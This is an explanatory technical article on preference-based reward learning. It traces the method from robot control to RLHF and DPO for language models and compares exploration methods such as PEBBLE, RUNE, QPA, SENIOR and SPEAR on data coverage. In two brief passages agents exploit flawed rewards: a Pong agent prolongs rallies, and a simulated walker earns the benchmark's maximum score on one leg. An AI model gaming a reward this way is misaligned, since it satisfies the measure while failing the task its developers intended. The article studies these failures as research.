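# From Continuous Control to Language Models: Exploration and Coverage in Preference-Based Reward Learning

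## What is preference-based reward learning, and what does data coverage mean?

Preference-based reward learning is a way to train a machine-learning system when nobody can write down a score for what it should do, but people can tell which of two attempts is better. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns to give higher scores to the behaviour people preferred. A policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, then learns to produce high-scoring behaviour through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. For language models, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

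The modern form of preference-based reward learning dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons of short video clips to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). Researchers later applied the method to language models, using comparisons of whole texts instead of clips.

The two settings share most of their mathematics and a weakness, which is that the reward model learns only from behaviours that somebody compared, while the policy may later produce entirely different ones. Coverage is how well the collected data represent the behaviours on which the reward model will be used.

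### The training loop

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the loop into four phases, which run in this order:

1. The policy produces behaviour. A simulated robot moves about, and the software stores segments, which are short stretches of states and actions. A language model receives a prompt and generates responses, which are complete texts.
2. A person looks at two segments, or two responses to the same prompt, and picks the better one. In many experiments a program stands in for the person and picks whichever has the higher true reward, a number that the experimenters know and the agent never sees.
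3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy so that it earns more of the predicted reward. The new policy then produces new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the clips lasted one or two seconds, and a contractor took three to five seconds to answer a typical query. Across eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

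Language-model training often goes through the loop only once. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline, in which developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples, collect comparisons between its responses, fit a reward model, and then run reinforcement learning. The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number.

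### From comparisons to rewards

How does a pile of "this one is better" judgements become a numerical reward? The standard answer is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one behaviour is a logistic function of the difference in rewards. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

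In continuous control there is no prompt, and a segment's reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. Otherwise the formula is the same.

Suppose the first response has reward 2 and the second has reward 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first response 73% of the time. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

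Training adjusts the reward model so that the judgements people actually made become as probable as possible. Write $y^+$ for the preferred response in each comparison, $y^-$ for the other, and $D$ for the set of comparisons. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, a preference for the first adds −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss, while a preference for the second adds −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Surprising judgements add more to the loss, so they have a larger effect on the network's weights.

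People also make mistakes that don't depend on how close the two options are. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This assumption lowers the 0.73 above to about 0.71 and caps all predicted probabilities at 0.95.

The loss depends only on differences in reward, so rewards of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt to the rewards doesn't change any predicted preference. This is harmless when choosing between responses to the same prompt, and it will be useful below.

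### A behaviour that nobody compared

The next hypothetical example has a more harmful gap. A robot can only walk, hop or roll. A person compares walking with hopping 100 times and prefers walking 73 times, but nobody compares rolling with anything.

The best fit makes the reward for walking about 1 higher than the reward for hopping, say 2 against 1. The loss contains no term for rolling, so the loss is the same (about 0.58 per comparison) whether rolling has a reward of −5, 0 or 50. More comparisons of walking with hopping would give a more precise estimate of the difference between those two rewards, but they still wouldn't determine the reward for rolling.

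A neural network outputs a number for any input, including rolling. That number depends on how the network generalises from walking and hopping, and it may be sensible or absurd. If it happens to be 3, a policy that maximises predicted reward will roll. Scoring a behaviour that was never compared too high does more harm than scoring it too low, because training pushes the policy towards overrated behaviours and leaves underrated ones unused.

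Something similar happened in practice when Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward because the policy later reached situations that had not appeared in early play. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

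### Measuring coverage

Theorists measure coverage with a ratio of probabilities. Let $\pi$ be the target policy, the one whose behaviour the reward model must score correctly, and let $\mu$ be the distribution that produced the data. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two over all prompts and responses:

$$C(\pi,\mu)=\max_{x,\,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

Return to the robot, and suppose this time that the data do contain a little rolling.

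| Behaviour | Probability in the data | Probability under the target policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Hop | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Roll | 0.01 | 0.80 | 80 |

The coefficient $C$ is 80. Suppose the reward model is perfect on walking and hopping and wrong only on rolling. Its average squared error on the data is small because rolling makes up 1% of the data, but its average squared error under the target policy is 80 times as large. In general, the squared error under the policy is at most $C$ times the squared error on the data. If the data contain no rolling, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

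The coefficient also affects how many comparisons are needed. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) analyses learning from a fixed set of comparisons between trajectories, which are complete runs of states and actions. In the worst case, the number of comparisons its algorithm needs grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence in general.

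Longer trajectories make coverage harder. Zhan and colleagues construct cases in which the ratio at each step is at most $C$ but the ratio for a whole trajectory of $H$ steps is $C^H$. A ratio of 2 per step can therefore compound to about a million over 20 steps. These are worst cases, and a reward model that generalises well from one behaviour to similar ones may need far less data. Still, they show why variety in individual actions doesn't guarantee coverage of complete behaviours.

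Papers differ over which policies the data must cover. Zhan and colleagues require coverage of a single target policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, distinguish global coverage, a bound that holds for every policy, from local coverage, a bound that holds only for policies near a given starting model. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, use coverability, which is the coefficient under the best possible data distribution. In the robot example, when rolling makes up 1% of the data, a policy that always rolls has a coefficient of 100. When all three behaviours have equal shares, no policy can have a coefficient above 3. Better data collection could therefore lower the coefficient from 100 to 3.

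### Collecting the data

In offline collection, all comparisons are made before policy training begins. In online collection, the current policy generates new behaviour during training, someone compares it, and the new comparisons are added to the data. Coverage then changes as the policy changes, and Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse this change in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*.

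Song and colleagues use "online" for methods that sample new responses from the policy but score them with a reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons. From here on, however, "online collection" always means collecting new comparisons.

The distinction between query selection and exploration matters even more for what follows. Query selection means choosing which of the behaviours already generated to send for comparison. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, used an ensemble of three reward models trained on the same task to predict the outcome of each comparison, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The results were mixed, and in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

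Query selection works on a fixed pool, so if the robot has never rolled, no selection rule can show a person a roll. Exploration changes the pool. Passive exploration gets variety only from the randomness of sampling from the current policy, so a policy that rolls once in 10,000 attempts will need 10,000 attempts, on average, to produce one roll. Deliberate exploration, which several robotics algorithms use, steers generation or data collection towards what is novel or uncertain.

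Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that deliberate exploration sometimes requires the agent to visit situations that may well be bad, because judgements about them would improve the reward model. They also note that most earlier work built its queries from behaviour already stored during policy training.

### Staying close to a reference model

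Language-model training adds a restraint that the robotics loop usually lacks. Developers keep a fixed copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalise the policy for departing from it. The KL-regularised objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell(x,y)\big],\qquad \ell(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

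where the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over prompts $x$ from a distribution $\rho$ and over the responses $y$ that the policy writes to them. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution lies from the reference model's, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

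This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

We can check this by solving the first equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective. For each prompt, this gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

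The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference model to increase the reward model's score. Suppose the reference model produces each of two responses half the time, and their rewards are 2 and 1. The best policy gives the better response a probability of 0.73 at β = 1, 0.88 at β = 0.5, and above 0.9999 at β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids the problem by running the solution backwards and writing the reward in terms of the policy:

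$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting a trainable policy π in place of π* in the cross-entropy loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

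Training the language model on this loss fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) serves as the reward. DPO started as an offline method, but developers can also apply the same loss to new comparisons as they arrive.

DPO has the same problem with behaviour that nobody compared. Suppose walk, hop and roll are three responses to one prompt, β = 1, and the reference model produces walk and hop half the time each and never produces roll. The best policy has probabilities 0.73, 0.27 and 0. But the comparisons involve only walk and hop, so the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between those two probabilities. A policy with probabilities 0.073, 0.027 and 0.90 has the same ratio and therefore the same loss, even though it rolls nine times out of ten. Song and colleagues prove a stronger result with a similar three-response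 example. Even if the rewards implied by the policy are nearly correct on everything the reference model generates, the policy can assign some probability to the third response, which makes its KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model handles this case better, because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. A single roll would incur an infinite penalty, which no finite reward can offset. The protection is weaker for real language models, which give almost every text some tiny probability. Song and colleagues note that the coverage coefficient can be enormous even when the KL divergence is modest. With a divergence of 10, a response that the policy produces half the time may be about 500 million times less likely under the reference model. In their summarisation experiments, the trained policies had divergences between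 27 and 69.

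## How do continuous-control methods use exploration to widen coverage?

In continuous control, a state is a short list of numbers, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot, and an action is an even shorter list of forces or movements. This makes it fairly easy to tell whether a state is new by checking that no stored state lies close to it. Several methods use this check to make an agent produce more varied segments for comparison.

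Most continuous-control methods train the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. SAC also trains a Q-function, a network that predicts how much reward will follow an action. The replay buffer matters for coverage because it supplies the segments that the teacher (a person or program) compares.

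### Exploring before the first comparison

At the start of training, the policy acts at random. A robot arm, for example, twitches near its starting position, and a person comparing two clips of this has little reason to prefer either. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore lets the agent explore before people compare any clips.

PEBBLE's exploration reward is based on how far a state lies from its neighbours. If $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the state $s_t$ among all the states in the replay buffer, the reward is

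$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^k\rVert.$$

Up to constants, the average of this quantity estimates the state entropy, a measure of how widely the agent's states are spread. Suppose a state is a single number and the buffer holds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5. With $k=1$, the reward is the log of the distance to the nearest other state, so the state 0.1 gets a reward of log 0.1, or about −2.3, while the state 5 gets log 4.8, or about 1.6. The policy learns to visit states like 5, and the reward there falls as visits accumulate. The calculation uses only the buffer and needs no additional network.

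The whole method runs as follows:

1. For about 10,000 steps, SAC trains the policy on the exploration reward alone.
2. The algorithm picks pairs of segments from the buffer, and the teacher compares them. An ensemble of three small reward models, each with three layers of 256 units, learns from the answers.
3. The updated reward models recalculate the reward of every step in the buffer. Lee and colleagues call this relabelling.
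4. SAC trains the policy on the relabelled buffer and collects new experience. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

Without relabelling, the buffer would mix rewards from many outdated reward models, and SAC would learn from all of them. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem with algorithms that discard old experience, but such algorithms need far more interaction with the environment. Relabelling also lets the policy later train on steps from the exploration phase, which had no task reward when the agent took them.

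On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. A modern version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match its counterpart trained on the true reward. Adding the exploration phase to this version improved it on two of the three tasks, so the benefit isn't specific to PEBBLE. Lee and colleagues also added PEBBLE's parts one at a time on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. Relabelling brought a large improvement, and the exploration phase then sped up learning and improved final performance.

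State entropy does not depend on the task, so an arm earns as much reward for swinging into an empty corner as for reaching an equally unfamiliar position beside the door handle. Once the comparisons begin, the only remaining exploration comes from the randomness that SAC builds into its policy.

Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, point out another weakness of seeking novelty. What counts as novel changes as data accumulate, so an agent may discover many states and still finish with a policy that visits only a small region. Their experiments cover navigation without preferences. In PEBBLE, this weakness should harm the policy more than the comparisons, because the comparisons are drawn from a buffer that still holds states the policy has stopped visiting.

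### Exploring where reward models disagree

*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) continues exploration after the comparisons have started and takes them into account. It uses the three reward models that PEBBLE already trains, which start from different random weights and learn from the same comparisons in different batches. The models tend to agree where there are many comparisons but may disagree where there are few.

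Their method, RUNE, takes the mean of the three predictions and adds a multiple of their standard deviation:

$$r_t^{\text{total}}=\hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t)+\beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t.$$

Suppose all three models score touching a door handle at 0.5, but score pushing the door at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Both behaviours have a mean score of 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.33 for pushing and zero for touching. The agent will therefore push the door, which gives the teacher examples of pushing to compare. This is a form of optimism, which means acting as if uncertain options were as good as the data still allow.

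The exploration is mild, though. Liang and colleagues set the bonus's initial weight, $\beta_0$, to 0.05 and limited each model's output to between −1 and 1, so the bonus cannot exceed about 0.06 per step. It mostly affects the choice between behaviours with similar predicted rewards. The weight also decays, halving after roughly 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps for the three values of $\rho$ they tried.

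RUNE uses only networks that PEBBLE already has. Liang and colleagues compared its exploration bonus with three others. The first rewards disagreement among five additional networks that predict the next state, the second rewards the prediction error of one such additional network, and the third is PEBBLE's state-entropy bonus, kept on throughout training. All three generally sped up PEBBLE's learning, but RUNE sped it up most. Increasing RUNE's ensemble from three reward models to five or seven made little difference.

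The next table gives success rates on six tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs, using the smaller of the two comparison budgets Liang and colleagues tried for that task.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
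| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |

RUNE has the higher mean every time, but the spreads are large. On Door Close, 0.80 ± 0.40 is what four complete successes and one complete failure give, so the whole improvement comes from a single run. On Door Unlock, one run in five failed even with RUNE. With the larger budgets, both methods reached 100% on Door Open and Door Close. On a seventh task, Button Press, RUNE raised the success rate of a different base algorithm from 0.35 ± 0.31 to 0.51 ± 0.27. The direction is consistent, but five runs per task are too few to say how large the effect is.

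Liang and colleagues also tested the reward models themselves on Door Open, measuring the distance between the learned and true rewards over a deliberately broad sample of states visited by a random policy. The reward learned with RUNE was closer to the true one. This matters for the coverage argument because a higher success rate alone could come from better policy training with an equally poor reward model.

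### Asking about recent behaviour

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues for less breadth, because comparisons are scarce and comparing two behaviours that the policy has already abandoned does little to improve the policy, even if it makes the reward model better on average.

In one example, a point must learn to move across a square to a goal from only eight comparisons. Segments chosen at random, or from the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most, were usually far from anything the current policy did. Choosing recent segments instead led to much faster learning.

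Their method, QPA, changes PEBBLE in a few places. It draws the segments for comparison from the most recent trajectories, usually the last 10, rather than from the 100 stored in their PEBBLE setup. SAC takes half of each training batch from the same recent trajectories, so that the Q-function is also accurate near the current policy. QPA cuts each compared pair into 20 pairs of shorter snippets with the same label. It uses a single reward model, partly because Hu and colleagues expected an ensemble to need too much compute when the reward model is a large language model.

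They support the idea with an error bound. Let ε be the average error of the reward model over the states and actions that the current policy visits, and let α be the average error of the Q-function as an estimate of future learned reward. If γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards, the average error in the predicted value of the policy is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha.$$

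With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step changes a policy's discounted return by at most 1. Errors in states the policy never visits have no effect on its return. Recent segments keep the coverage coefficient from the previous section low for the current policy.

But the bound applies only to the current policy. Training changes the policy, and the bound doesn't limit the reward model's errors in states the new policy will visit. QPA works if the policy changes slowly enough for each batch of comparisons to remain useful until the next one arrives.

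The locomotion results clearly favour QPA. On a walking task with 100 comparisons, QPA averaged 803 and PEBBLE averaged 389, while SAC with the true reward scored 949. On Meta-World, the gains were small compared with the standard deviations. In Drawer Open with 3,000 comparisons, for example, QPA succeeded 65% of the time and PEBBLE 58%, with standard deviations above 40 percentage points for both.

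Hu and colleagues also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the entire replay buffer, and performance on the locomotion tasks fell. They present this as evidence that too much exploration in query selection is harmful. This doesn't contradict RUNE, because the older part of the buffer holds behaviour the policy no longer produces, whereas RUNE's bonus makes the policy produce new behaviour. An agent could explore with a bonus and still send only its recent segments to the teacher.

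### Exploring near preferred states

RUNE's bonus can also send the agent to places irrelevant to the task if the reward models disagree there. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu et al., 2025) tries to keep exploration close to what the teacher prefers.

Their bonus uses only the position of the robot's end-effector, the gripper at the end of the arm. That is three coordinates out of the 39 numbers that the agent observes in Meta-World. SENIOR estimates how densely a set of stored positions fills each part of space by placing a small bell curve on every position and averaging the curves, a technique called kernel density estimation. It does this twice. The density $\hat f_P$ comes from the comparison data and is meant to be high where the teacher prefers the gripper to be. The density $\hat f_E$ comes from the agent's own experience. The bonus for a position $p$ is their ratio, rescaled to lie between 0 and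 1:

$$g(p)=\frac{\hat f_P(p)}{\hat f_E(p)},\qquad r^{\text{int}}(p)=\frac{g(p)-g_{\min}}{g_{\max}-g_{\min}}.$$

As in RUNE, the agent receives the learned reward plus this bonus times a decaying weight.

For example, in a task with a door lock, the starting position might have a preference density of 0.6 and a visit density of 0.6, so the ratio of the two is 1. A position beside the lock might have densities of 0.3 and 0.05, for a ratio of 6, and a far corner might have densities of 0.001 and 0.01, for a ratio of 0.1. SENIOR would rescale these ratios to bonuses of about 0.15, 1 and 0. A state-entropy reward would instead be highest in the corner, because the agent has been there least.

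This also limits what SENIOR can discover. A position earns a large bonus only if the comparison data already contain positions near it, so something else must first bring the agent there. In SENIOR's experiments, PEBBLE's initial exploration phase can do that. The bonus then adds data around the positions the teacher seems to prefer, rather than across the whole space.

SENIOR needs a second buffer but no additional network. The buffer holds 1,000 sampled steps with their bonuses, and the algorithm refreshes it every 500 or 1,000 steps. The policy trains on a mixture of this buffer and the ordinary one. Density estimates work here because three coordinates describe most of what matters about the gripper, whereas text has no comparably small set of coordinates.

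SENIOR also changes query selection. From a random set of segment pairs, it keeps the 30% in which the gripper moves around most, then selects those in which the gripper's direction of movement differs most between the two segments. Ni and colleagues expect people to find these pairs easier to compare.

They tested the method on six Meta-World tasks, with 250 comparisons for four of them and 1,000 for Door Open and Door Unlock. They ran it on top of PEBBLE and on top of MRN, an algorithm that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting Q-function fits the comparisons. These are the success rates after one million steps, averaged over five runs:

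| Task | PEBBLE | RUNE | QPA | SENIOR on PEBBLE | SENIOR on MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 82% | 54% | 90% | 92% | 98% |
| Window Close | 60% | 80% | 26% | 98% | 100% |
| Handle Press | 42% | 58% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| Window Open | 20% | 60% | 36% | 68% | 90% |
| Door Open | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Door Unlock | 52% | 48% | 28% | 84% | 96% |
| Average | 53% | 60% | 53% | 86% | 97% |

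MRN averaged 54% alone and 70% with RUNE's bonus. The combination with MRN therefore accounts for part of the 97%, and the fairest comparison with PEBBLE is 86% against 53%.

SENIOR changes both the exploration bonus and the query selection, so the table doesn't show how much of those 33 points comes from exploration. To separate the two, Ni and colleagues removed each part in turn from the MRN version. Either part alone beat plain MRN, and the two together did best. Query selection accounted for most of the improvement in Door Lock, while the exploration bonus did well in Handle Press.

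These rankings should not carry much weight until somebody repeats the comparison independently. On Door Unlock, Hu and colleagues found QPA ahead of PEBBLE by 80% to 74% with 2,000 comparisons, while Ni and colleagues found it behind by 28% to 52% with 1,000. The two groups used different budgets and settings, and the spreads in Hu and colleagues' results were wide enough for the order to change by chance. Each group also ranked its own method first.

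Ni and colleagues also tested four tasks on a real UR5 robot arm. They adjusted the simulator to resemble the real setup, retrained every method there, and ran the best policy from all of each method's runs 20 times on the arm. SENIOR on MRN succeeded in 85% of trials at opening a door, 100% at closing it, 90% at opening a box and 60% at closing the box. PEBBLE succeeded in 50%, 45%, 30% and 10%, respectively. QPA opened the simulated door every time but the real one only 30% of the time. These trials show that SENIOR's policies transferred better from simulation to the real arm. All the learning happened in simulation, so the trials don't test exploration on a physical robot.

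### Exploring just beyond the current policy

In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) aim for a middle course between QPA, which stays close to the policy's current behaviour, and RUNE, which may lead the policy anywhere the reward models disagree. They argue that work on query selection has neglected the limited coverage of the preference buffer, which stores the behaviours that the teacher has compared. The reward model's errors on unfamiliar behaviour do the most direct harm near the current policy, where they misguide the next update.

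Zhu and colleagues' method, Proximal Policy Exploration (PPE), explores regions near the policy that have few samples. It then sends the teacher a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories, so that the reward model improves on new behaviour without losing accuracy on old behaviour. They report that PPE used both comparisons and interaction more efficiently than the baselines across their continuous-control tasks. An earlier workshop version, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), combined exploration near the policy with QPA-style queries and also found that more diverse feedback made each comparison more useful.

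Suppose the robot from the previous section walks slowly under its current policy. After the next few updates, it is more likely to walk fast than to roll, so a comparison involving fast walking is more likely to be useful soon. PPE thus aims for something close to what Song and colleagues call local coverage, except that the region to cover moves with the policy. The drawback is that a very different and much better behaviour may stay undiscovered for a long time.

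*PB$^2$* (2025) uses more resources to reach distant behaviour, training several policies at once. One of them, the anchor, maximises only the learned reward. The others also receive a diversity reward, computed with a discriminator, a network that predicts which policy produced a given state. The diversity reward for policy $i$ in state $s$ is $\log q(i\mid s)-\log p(i)$, where $q(i\mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to policy $i$ and $p(i)$ is that policy's share of the population. With four equally common policies, a state that identifies its policy with certainty earns log 4, or about 1.39, and a state that all four visit equally often earns 0. The segments for comparison come from the recent trajectories of every policy. The method therefore needs a discriminator and several policies, each with its own replay buffer.

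### What scripted teachers leave untested

All the numerical comparison results above come from scripted teachers, programs that judge by the true reward in place of a person. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark whose code RUNE and QPA build on, also uses an exploration phase followed by comparisons from a simulated teacher. Scripted teachers make experiments fast and repeatable, and Hu and colleagues also defend them as unbiased. But this kind of scripted teacher never makes mistakes, even on comparisons a person would find difficult.

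Relying on scripted teachers is a particular problem for research on exploration, because exploration is meant to show the teacher unfamiliar behaviour, which people may find hard to judge. A scripted teacher ranks two aimless swings of an arm as accurately as it ranks an open door above a closed one. If a person's answers about the swings are close to random, the comparisons that exploration makes possible are less useful than experiments with scripted teachers suggest.

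When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong, success with SENIOR's query selection fell on both tasks they tried. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which by itself would make only about 5% of the labels wrong.

SENIOR's query selection is meant to find pairs that people can compare easily, but it was tested with a scripted teacher, for which every pair is easy. Easier comparisons can't explain the gains, so the experiments leave SENIOR's main argument for this kind of selection untested.

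Lee and colleagues also tested PEBBLE with themselves as the human teachers. They taught a simulated one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. The benchmark's own reward let a two-legged walker earn the maximum score while using only one leg, but with 200 human comparisons it learned to walk on both. These demonstrations show why human comparisons are useful. However, they don't show whether exploration helped, because the teachers knew the algorithm well and there was no version without the exploration phase.

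### Exploration with an imperfect judge

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scripted teacher with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model receives a task description and two images, and either picks the better one or abstains. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues gave five such models pairs of frames from demonstrations. When the frames were one to five steps apart, the models abstained 76% of the time, and about 62% of their remaining answers were right. When the frames were more than 30 steps apart, they abstained 28% of the time, and 99.7% of their remaining answers were right.

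Similar behaviours thus produce few usable labels, and an unskilled policy produces mostly similar behaviours. SPEAR deals with this in two ways. For query selection, a small network predicts whether the judge will give an answer, and SPEAR multiplies this probability by the expected information from the comparison. For exploration, it adds two mechanisms:

- **Warm-up reward.** The vision-language model writes a rough reward function in code, based on things like the distance between the gripper and an object. The policy trains on this until it stops improving, and then switches to the reward learned from comparisons.
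- **Relay exploration.** The learned policy and a purely random policy take turns in control. The probability of a random turn falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so at episode 100 it is a tenth of what it was at the start.

Across six Meta-World tasks, SPEAR's final success rate averaged 88.9%, compared with 65.1% for an earlier method that queried a vision-language model about randomly chosen pairs. PEBBLE averaged 51.4% even with perfect labels from a scripted teacher, so better labels alone were evidently not enough. But SPEAR also had help from its warm-up reward, which contains knowledge of the task that PEBBLE doesn't get.

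To test the parts separately, Wu and colleagues used a simulated judge that abstained and made mistakes about as often as the five real models. The success rates for the exploration mechanisms, with standard deviations, were:

| Exploration | Around 500,000 steps | Last 100,000 of one million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mechanism | 1.7 ± 2.5% | 24.8 ± 16.2% |
| Relay exploration only | 26.1 ± 21.6% | 73.6 ± 19.5% |
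| Warm-up reward only | 39.8 ± 17.8% | 67.0 ± 21.9% |
| Both | 92.7 ± 8.9% | 88.3 ± 11.7% |

Relay exploration roughly tripled the final success rate without measuring novelty. It estimates no density, uses no disagreement between models and needs no trained network. Some of the gains that RUNE and SENIOR get from their carefully designed bonuses might therefore come from added variety of any kind. Wu and colleagues did not compare relay exploration with such bonuses, so this remains a guess.

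Query selection also affected success. On Drawer Open, again with the simulated judge, final success was 14% with random queries, 21% with queries chosen only for information, 70% with queries chosen only for answerability, and 81% with queries chosen for both. With a real vision-language model, SPEAR without the warm-up reward needed 960 queries to reach 30% success on that task, of which 676 gave usable labels after abstentions. The earlier method needed 1,640 queries, of which 729 gave usable labels. Most of the difference came from SPEAR asking fewer questions that the judge couldn't answer.

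Wu and colleagues also ran the entire loop on a physical robot, a Mobile ALOHA, with no training in simulation. It learned to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball, with 500 to 720 comparisons per task. Learning to open the drawer took 18,200 steps of about one second each, roughly five hours of movement, and someone had to reset the drawer by hand between episodes. Unrestricted exploration could press the arm too hard against objects, so they confined exploration to a safe region and penalised movements that an obstacle blocked.

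## What changes when the actions are tokens of text?

The methods above rely on being able to tell whether a robot's state is new. This is much harder for text, mainly because similar texts can mean opposite things, whereas similar robot movements usually have similar results. The number of possible texts, a common explanation, matters less because there are also far too many possible robot movements to try one by one.

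### A robot task and a text task side by side

Reinforcement learning describes both settings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, a transition rule that gives the next state, a reward function and a distribution of starting states.

Meta-World, the source of most of the robot-arm results above, is a typical example from control. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) lists what the 39 numbers in each observation mean. The gripper's position takes three numbers and its opening takes one. Each of up to two objects takes three numbers for its position and four for its orientation, which brings the total to 18. The other 21 numbers are the same 18 measurements from the previous step and the goal's three coordinates. An action has four numbers, three for the gripper's movement and one for its fingers. The original benchmark paper, *Meta-World*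 (2019), limits each to between −1 and 1.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines a token-level MDP for text. The state is the prompt plus every token generated so far, and the action is the next token. Each transition appends that token to the text, and the episode ends when the model generates an end token. The number of available actions is the vocabulary size, which is 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 and about 256,000 for Google's Gemma models.

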